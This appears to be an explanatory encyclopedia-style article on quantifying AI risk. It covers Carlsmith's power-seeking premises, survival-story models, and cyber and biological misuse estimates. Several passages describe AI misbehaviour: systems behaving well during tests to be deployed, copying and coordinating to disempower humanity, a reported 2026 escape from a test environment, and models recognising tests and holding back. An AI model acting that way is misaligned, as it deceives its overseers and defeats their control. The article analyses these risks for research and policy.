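In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. This probability has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't quite the same estimate.

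### Objections and evidence

When the report came out, a common objection to the feasibility premise was that 2070 was too soon. David Wallace and Leopold Aschenbrenner, two of the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited, gave the premise 10 and 25 per cent respectively. Carlsmith gave it 65 per cent, relying on colleagues' forecasts and expert opinion. AI has since progressed faster than either group in the persuasion tournament expected, which favours the higher estimates. With more than four decades left until 2070, 65 per cent now looks low.

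Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that companies might not need APS systems, because a collection of specialised tools, none of which plans or understands power, could do much of the valuable work. But many jobs seem to require planning, and systems may learn to plan as a by-product of training whether or not anyone wants them to. Companies now spend well over a billion dollars a year on building AI agents, which mostly settles the question. Some other design, without strategic awareness, might still be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible.

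Reviewers' estimates for alignment difficulty ran from 0.1 to 80 per cent. Ben Garfinkel, who gave 15 per cent, thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, because developers can penalise every visible attempt during training and tests should catch many of the rest. The reply is that training selects for good behaviour without letting developers inspect the objectives behind it, and a system whose objectives depend on being deployed could further them by behaving well during tests. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, cites a DeepMind list of almost 100 cases in which AI systems pursued something their designers didn't want. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 shows that unwanted behaviour can now include real intrusions, but that happened during testing, and the premise is about systems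 that look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The strongest objection to the high-impact failure premise is that smaller accidents would probably come first and people would respond to them. Superforecasters who assessed the argument gave this premise a probability of only 25 per cent, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Carlsmith answers the objection by arguing that developers differ widely in caution and that the careless ones put pressure on the others to keep up. The 2026 escape was this kind of warning, but the response to it is weak evidence for either side. The EU's enforcement powers took effect soon afterwards, but on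 a date set years earlier, and companies have kept building more capable systems.

The superforecasters gave disempowerment a 5 per cent probability. A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of control over everyone, and defenders would have governments, control over computer chips and probably well-behaved AI systems. But the premise assumes that earlier defences have already failed badly. A misaligned system could also copy itself, coordinate with its copies, and wait until open conflict was worth the risk. No event up to December 2026 has tested this directly. The nearest substitute is analysis of hypothetical attacks, such as RAND's study of extinction scenarios.

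The last premise is partly a question of ethics, which is why Carlsmith was unwilling to defer to the superforecasters' 40 per cent. Someone might reject it if they think that highly intelligent systems would come to share good values, or that the systems' lives would be worth living. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence by itself leads to good values. A program built to lose at chess doesn't start playing to win as it gets smarter. The possibility that AI lives have value is harder to dismiss, and better forecasting won't resolve it.

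### Fifteen percentage points either way

The table shows how the 5.1 per cent figure changes when the probability of one premise changes by 15 percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Premise changed | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Incentives | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| High-impact failure | 4.0% | 6.3% |
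| Disempowerment | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Catastrophe | 4.3% | 5.4% (at the maximum of 100%) |
| All six | 0.8% | 18.4% |

No single change doubles or halves the result, but changing all six together moves it by a factor of 23. Few people could say with confidence that their estimates for events like these are accurate to within 15 percentage points. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he entered his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, then revised this to about 4. He called the difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

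A 15-point change affects the final estimate most when it is made to the premises with the lowest probabilities, because 15 points is a larger share of 40 than of 80. Even if faster AI progress made feasibility and incentives both certain, Carlsmith's other four figures would give only 9.9 per cent. The rise to more than 10 per cent therefore probably also reflects more pessimism about the later premises, unless it comes from routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

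### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that 5 per cent is much too low. He objects partly to the method, which critics say leads to an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. This error could arise in several ways.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully account for the earlier premises being true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of two steps towards disaster has a 90 per cent chance, and in a careful world each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step on its own is 50 per cent likely, and multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second step rises to 82 per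 cent and the correct chance of disaster is 41 per cent. To avoid this error, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened and consider what else is likely to be true of it.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80 per cent can't get more than about 26 per cent by multiplying six premises, or about 11 per cent with ten, however strong the evidence.

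The chain of premises also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. A developer might release a dangerous system that didn't even look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity. People might hand power to AI systems voluntarily, in which case the damage may never reach a trillion dollars. Carlsmith accepts that the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound for power-seeking catastrophes and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

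In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defends splitting the argument into premises because leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. The multiplication is sound if the conditional probabilities are right. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledges that this check is weak, because someone who has spent months with six premises will tend to choose three numbers that give a matching result.

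The opposite worry is that the argument makes catastrophe seem too likely. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts, although it can't be. Carlsmith describes the scenario as "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that visions of this type are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. Stories of disaster also tend to leave out what people would do to prevent it. Someone who looked only at the incentives might not have predicted that countries would cut back on nuclear power after accidents or mostly avoid human cloning.

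Comparing the product with a direct estimate doesn't show which bias is stronger. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, while their overall estimate was 1 per cent, though some of that gap may be an artefact because medians don't multiply exactly. Critics of long chains can take both gaps as signs that multiplication understates the risk, but a vivid story could equally have inflated the direct estimates.

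### Ranges instead of single numbers

Modellers later turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software. Users can enter six probabilities, select any of the reviewers and compare the results. The software can also replace each figure with a distribution whose width reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. It then randomly draws a value for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. With all the reviewers included, about half of the results were below 1 per cent, and about a tenth were above 15 per cent.

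Widening the distributions lowers the median estimate of risk, but this doesn't mean that expected harm is lower, because expected harm depends on the average. With Carlsmith's figures as the starting point, the median fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent as the uncertainty grew. A small example shows how the median can fall while the average stays the same. Suppose a catastrophe needs two premises to be true, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Their median is 9 per cent, but their average is 25 per cent, the same as if each premise had a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

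The illusion reverses when the question is about survival instead of catastrophe. If survival needs two things to go right, with the same uncertainty about each, the median chance of survival is 9 per cent, and extra uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous.

The software draws the six values independently, so it can't represent the careless world, in which several premises are likely for the same reason. Such shared causes would raise the average, from 25 to 41 per cent in the earlier example. The distributions are therefore good for showing how far experts disagree, but they don't resolve critics' most serious objection to the chain.

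The model also lets users factor in broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom, or the fact that humans have displaced less intelligent species. Participants at a workshop on the model suggested giving these considerations as much weight as the six premises together. If the considerations implied a probability of 1 per cent and the premises implied 5 per cent, the combined estimate would be 3 per cent. The weights are also a matter of judgement, since no data determine them.

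### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive, and describe four "survival stories":

- technical plateau, in which the science proves too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful AI;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
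- alignment, in which powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

They treat the four as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The assessor estimates the chance that each layer works if the ones before it have failed, subtracts it from 100 per cent to get the chance of failure, and multiplies the four failures. Their table imagines people with different views:

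| Chance that the layer works | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

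For the alignment fan, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of survival differ only by a factor of three. Someone who gives every layer between 5 and 25 per cent ends up between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper prints 24 per cent for the lower end, which would be right for five layers.)

Cappelen and colleagues think the chance that AI destroys humanity is significant, for example at least 5 per cent. To put the risk no higher than that, a person who is 80 per cent sure that AI progress will plateau must also be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if it doesn't, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They consider that much confidence hard to justify. A ban that halted AI progress would need rival countries to cooperate. An AI that ignored humanity and left for space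 wouldn't be enough for alignment, because companies would go back to building AI they could use. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches.

Much of the pessimism comes from the time span, which is a few thousand years. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for a decade but hardly for a millennium. Small failures of oversight also add up. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of destruction within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade as safety methods improve, the total chance never rises above about 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each new capability could bring a dangerous period before safety catches up. The total risk then depends on how bad and how frequent those periods are, and the paper doesn't estimate either.

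### Why the two methods can disagree

The two methods estimate different things. Carlsmith's figure is for power-seeking AI by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and include terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity. Their "destruction" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out a world in which AI systems rule while people run their own lives, which Carlsmith's "disempowerment" could include.

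Carlsmith's six premises and the four survival stories also place the burden of proof differently. A sceptic who assigns a 30 per cent probability to any speculative claim about the future would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.07 per cent using the six premises, but at 24 per cent using the four survival stories. The sceptic knows no more about AI in one case than in the other. The estimates differ because doubting the premises makes catastrophe seem less likely, while doubting the survival stories makes it seem more likely.

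Carlsmith's estimate is too low if he overlooked a route to disaster, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' estimate is too high if they overlooked a route to survival. They mention that an assessor could add a layer for other survival stories. A layer with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve every figure in the bottom row of their table.

An assessor with consistent beliefs must get the same answer from both methods for the same event and deadline. Carlsmith's numbers fit roughly into the layers. The chance that neither plateau happens is 52 per cent, the chance that alignment then fails is 40 per cent, and the last three premises give a 25 per cent chance that people fail to contain the result. The product is again about 5 per cent. An assessor who gets very different answers from the two methods has inconsistent beliefs and should work out which number to give up.

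Neither method fits if any one of many failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain, where six conditions must all hold, with Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent. Whether that picture is right depends mainly on whether a careful majority could stop a careless developer in time.

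### Finding the disagreement

The reviewers answered the same six questions, so their answers show where they disagree. This table compares David Thorstad, a philosopher and the most sceptical of the named reviewers, with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo and the superforecasters.

| Premise | Thorstad | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 75% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 20% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
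| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| High-impact failure | 30% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 44% |

Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's products differ by a factor of about two million. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 750, disempowerment for 190, and the other four premises combined for about 14. They nearly agree about when powerful AI will be feasible, so debating timelines would do little to bring their estimates closer.

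The superforecasters' total was low because of the last three premises. They put the combined probability of the first three twice as high as Carlsmith did, but that of the last three at about a fiftieth of his. They expected developers to build systems that are hard to align, but expected people to limit the damage. More evidence that alignment is hard would therefore change their total little, while a convincing account of how a contained failure becomes a permanent loss of human power might change it a great deal.

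Some of the differences may still come from how people define terms. Thorstad wanted a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness, and someone who defines them strictly will see less incentive to build systems that qualify. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also divides the argument differently, with one claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment and another that some misaligned systems will seek power.

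Breaking the case into premises doesn't supply their probabilities, but an assessor with no evidence on the whole question may find some on one part of it. For example, researchers can test whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest nobody is watching, and the results bear on how difficult alignment is. But researchers can't run a trial of disempowerment, so any estimate of its probability, whether 0.5 per cent or 95 per cent, remains a judgement. Multiplying that estimate by those for the other five premises doesn't make it more reliable.

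## Quantitative risk models for misuse

Deliberate misuse is easier to model than an AI takeover, because people already commit many of the crimes that AI could make worse. Police, insurers and victims have records of how often criminals attack computer networks and what the damage costs. A modeller can start from those records, estimate how much AI changes each part of an attack, and calculate a yearly loss in dollars. There are hardly any records of biological attacks, and modellers have made much less progress on them.

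### Trees from the nuclear industry

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, according to Jackson and colleagues' survey of open problems. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches forwards, depending on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back to the smaller failures that could have caused it.

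A simplified reactor example with invented numbers shows how the two are used together. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and if it fails, radiation has a 10 per cent chance of escaping from the building. Multiplying the pipe-break frequency by the two probabilities along that branch of the event tree gives one escape in a million years.

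The 1 per cent comes from a fault tree. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power supply fails. Each pump has a 5 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Engineers call this combination an AND gate. The power supply has a 0.75 per cent chance of failing. Since either problem stops the cooling, an OR gate combines them, and the probability that cooling fails is 1 − (0.9975 × 0.9925), or about 1 per cent.

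This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one maintenance error can disable both, so that the second pump fails half the time when the first does, the chance of losing both rises to 2.5 per cent. Emergency cooling then fails 3.2 per cent of the time, and the risk from the reactor is about three times the estimate based on the diagram.

Such trees require that engineers can list failures in advance, which they can't do for AI, and that parts behave much the same from year to year. Jackson and colleagues point out that a language model's reasoning is opaque and that its errors can look like correct answers. Companies also replace their models every few months, while a pump's failure rate may stay the same for decades. Human attackers, unlike mechanical parts, look for another way in when one is blocked.

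Misuse models avoid part of the first problem by putting the attacker's success, instead of the AI's failure, at the top of the tree. Security specialists know the usual steps of a computer intrusion fairly well, whichever AI system helps with them. Modellers can deal with the second problem by making the probability of each step depend on the AI's capability.

### From a test score to a dollar figure

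Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybercrime, standard lists of the three give 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small set that past cases and common sense support.
2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step of the attack.
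3. Estimate every quantity for a world without useful AI, which is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. These are usually benchmarks, meaning standard sets of tasks, that resemble the steps of the attack and that current models can't yet fully solve.
5. Ask experts how much AI of a given ability would change each quantity. The change is the uplift.
6. Combine all the estimates in a simulation.

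The baseline comes from crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews it. To test whether one reviewer was checking the numbers, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

The fifth step uses the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi technique that doesn't seek consensus. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step if it had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and everything easier, but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

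The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation which, like the software built on Carlsmith's premises, repeatedly draws random values and multiplies them together. Each round takes all its values from a single expert's ranges, because someone who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often. The ranges matter because experts tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as damage, the method estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $0.5 million to $6 million, the estimated average is $1.75 million.

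Splitting the risk into four quantities also shows how modest changes compound, as in this invented case:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 14 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $231 million |

The expected damage more than doubles, although none of the quantities behind it rises by more than 40 per cent. The real effect could be larger, since more groups will presumably try if attacks succeed more often, a link Murray and colleagues leave out. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

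### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. (Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.) The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise the expected damage considerably further.

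AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase in risk across scenarios. A safeguard that only stopped novices, or only limited the number of attempts, would therefore miss much of the added risk.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. (Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment.) This may be because unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers. But the fall may also be an artefact of how the team got its estimates. Only nine of the 43 specialists it approached agreed to take part, and they assessed a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model that played five invented cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts often gave narrower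 and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

The one scenario that both groups assessed gives some idea of the error. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so if three of the four quantities are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

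The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Nine people are too few to show what specialists in general would say. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model also leaves out any improvement in defences. The comparison between scenarios may be more useful, but it too depends mostly on the simulated experts.

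### When steps depend on one another

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building larger Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact, such as how convincing AI-written messages are, and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but a simple one in which each step depends only on the previous step and the AI's benchmark score. Jackson and colleagues want to add defences, access to models and trends in crime, and to keep updating the result.

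A small network with invented numbers shows what this adds. In it, AI has a 30 per cent chance of giving ordinary criminals expert-level help. An attack has two steps, each of which succeeds 60 per cent of the time with that help and 20 per cent without it. Both steps depend on the same unknown fact, whether AI provides the help, as in the earlier example of a careless world. The attack's chance of success is therefore 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.04, or 13.6 per cent.

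Now a laboratory runs a test that an AI capable of expert-level help passes 80 per cent of the time and a weaker one passes 10 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it can give expert-level help rises from 30 to 77 per cent under Bayes' rule, and the attack's chance of success rises from 13.6 to about 29 per cent. If the AI fails, the attack's chance of success falls to 6.8 per cent.

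An assessor can also include doubts about the test itself. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the AI may have recognised the test and held back. If even an expert-level system would pass only half the time, the attack's estimated chance of success when the AI fails the test is 10.2 per cent instead of 6.8. Murray and colleagues expect such doubts to outweigh other uncertainties in future models, because one set of misleading tests would make every scenario look safer than it is.

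Investigators can also use the calculation to work back from an incident to its probable cause. If an attack succeeds, the chance that criminals have expert-level help rises to 79 per cent, which in turn raises the estimates for every other attack that would need such help.

Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing but don't fill in its probabilities. Their sources show why estimating them would take work. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. But ChatGPT came out nearly halfway through that period, so AI may not have caused the whole rise.

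The main drawback of a large network is the number of judgements it needs. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Someone also has to revise the arrows as attackers change their methods. Jackson and colleagues note that many of the available figures come from security companies, which have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. For now, a small network that covers the few causes shared by many attacks is probably more useful than a large one that relies on guesses.

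### Putting a price on releasing a model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler formula to compare ways of releasing an AI model. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. It adds up the results and multiplies the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model over the internet, higher if anyone can download it and lower if the company restricts access.

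The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals and on worldwide security spending, and it leaves out some losses, such as stolen trade secrets. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many report nothing and the FBI doesn't cover the whole world.

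Anterola and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as their example model. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They therefore gave AI-assisted attacks on large companies a 60 per cent chance of success.

For ransomware against large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year × 50 per cent × $4 million, or $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 10 per cent more attempts, which makes 5,000 × 60 per cent × $4 million, or $12 billion. The same procedure for ten types of attack gives these totals:

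| Attackers | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled, attacking in bulk | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business fraud and small-firm ransomware | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled intruders in large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite groups | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attackers at the level of states | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

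The calculation counts only the additional attempts. It assumes AI does not help criminals who would have attacked anyway, although the formula can include such help. If they had the same success rates as the newcomers in the first three rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also assumes AI does not help defenders. If AI-assisted defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm in the first two rows, where automated defence is most mature, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

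The total also depends little on how capable the model is. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because the first two rows don't use the test result. Their second estimate of the success rate, which multiplies the chances of the separate steps, is 8.4 per cent instead of 60 per cent. Using it would cut the third row from $18 billion to $2.5 billion, but the total only to about $52 billion. The large share of low-skilled crime is itself an assumption, since they chose the ten baselines to add up to $500 billion.

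The next table gives the added harm in billions of dollars under each form of release, for the low, central and high baseline estimates.

| Release | $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone can use it online | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Only vetted customers can use it | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
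| Only the company can use it | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while the table covers a year of mostly small crimes. To stay below $1 billion on the central estimate, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level when anyone can use the model. Vetting customers appears to achieve this only because they assume that it excludes nearly all low-skilled criminals. If the checks failed to prevent 2 per cent of the added harm, the remaining harm would be about $1.4 billion a year.

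### Why biological attacks get no figure

Anterola and colleagues began a similar calculation for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but stopped before reaching a number. Cybercrime records could correct a wrong estimate of any of the three factors. But almost no one has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three factors, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

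The choice of indicator is also a problem. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that is too hard for current models, that outsiders have validated and that covers an attack from beginning to end. They found that the simulated company network came close to meeting these criteria for cybercrime, but no biological test meets all three. Leading models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology questions, against about 22 per cent for human experts. This test measures knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

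The chance of completing a series of steps depends heavily on the steps least likely to succeed. Suppose an undertaking has four steps, with chances of success of 50, 10, 10 and 20 per cent. The chance of completing all four is 0.1 per cent. If AI makes the first step certain, that chance only doubles, to 0.2 per cent. Raising the other three by half, to 15, 15 and 30 per cent, would more than triple the original figure. AI could therefore answer every factual question perfectly and still change the overall risk rather little.

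Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on this for long. If an attacker can try three independent routes through a step, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing the step is about 27 per cent, so a model with one route per step understates the risk. Laboratory automation and AI design tools are also starting to make some of the practical steps easier.

Some researchers forecast the consequences of a possible finding instead of waiting for a complete model. Luca Righetti (2025), as described by Murray and colleagues, asks what would follow if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could carry out a difficult laboratory task by 10 percentage points. The answer depends heavily on how many people would try to do harm. With invented numbers, if a million people have the relevant education and one in ten million would make an attempt in any year, a 10-point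 increase adds one capable attempt per century. If one in 100,000 would, it adds one per year. Researchers can use such a forecast to see that intent matters as much as ability, but not to estimate how common intent is.

### Trials with human volunteers

A human uplift trial compares people who plan or carry out a task with an AI system's help to people who do it without. The difference between the groups can show how much the AI helped, which experts otherwise have to guess.

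In an early trial, published in 2024, RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, giving some only internet access and others a language model as well. The two groups' plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. But with only 15 teams, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. Anterola and colleagues report that people who used Claude Opus 4 in 2025 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and that the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat a ratio of 2 as a warning sign. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The samples were small and the ratios had no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The newer model might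 also have recognised the test and done less than it could. A ratio of 2 wouldn't mean that an attack was twice as likely to succeed, because the scores measured volunteers' written work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial run by Amazon researchers and outside specialists. Volunteers planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. For most of these attacks, the volunteers had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group used only a search engine, another used the AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from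 how much it helped them improve one. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material uplift, meaning one that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological attacks. The other three results are somewhat reassuring about that model and those volunteers, but they provide little evidence about experts, whom the trial excluded, or about later models. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria in advance, and the risk of false positives is a good reason to do so. A study that made eight independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, without correcting for their number, would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

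These trials all stop at the planning stage, so they are good evidence on whether AI helps people write better plans but weak evidence on whether those people could carry them out. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a usable estimate would need experts' judgements of how much AI helps at each practical step, which nobody has yet collected in a form that several companies accept.

### Do the numbers look more exact than they are?

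These models can give a false impression of precision. Anterola and colleagues report a total of $67.90 billion, although its baseline could be anywhere within a tenfold range. A minister who sees only the total in a briefing will not know how uncertain it is. Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their errors. If each of four quantities could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81.

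Jackson and colleagues answer that a model can report a range of possibilities instead of a single number. This helps only if the experts know how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues checked whether specialists whose answers were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. Some did, with a correlation of 0.8, but for others the correlation was as low as 0.08.

Publishing a risk model's numbers lets other people find its mistakes. Because Anterola and colleagues published every input, anyone can recalculate their $67.9 billion total to include existing criminals and see that it more than doubles. Nobody can recalculate a statement that AI poses a "significant" cyber risk. Murray and colleagues add that outcomes can show a numerical prediction to be wrong, so if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its makers have to revise it.

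The models can also rank safeguards when they can't measure the risk. A measure that halves the chance of success in every type of attack removes half of the expected harm, whether that is $7 billion or $700 billion, so it prevents more harm than one that deters a tenth of attackers. Errors in the baseline cancel out in this comparison, but not when two safeguards affect different crimes. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, stopping the added low-skilled crime and fraud is worth almost three times as much as stopping the added intrusions into large companies, but that ratio follows from how they chose to divide the $500 billion.

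How much precision a company needs depends on its decision. On the lowest baseline, letting anyone use the example model online adds an estimated $13.6 billion a year in harm, so the true figure would still exceed $1 billion even if the estimate were thirteen times too high. The case for releasing it to vetted customers is much weaker, because on the highest baseline the result would cross $1 billion if vetting let through only 1.6 times as many criminals as assumed. The company would have to measure how many get through before relying on that result.

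## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies base their safety frameworks on tests of what a model can do, which a company can run even when it can't estimate how much harm a new model would cause. Each framework lists abilities that could lead to a catastrophe and sets out what the company will do once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations".

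### A test in place of a probability

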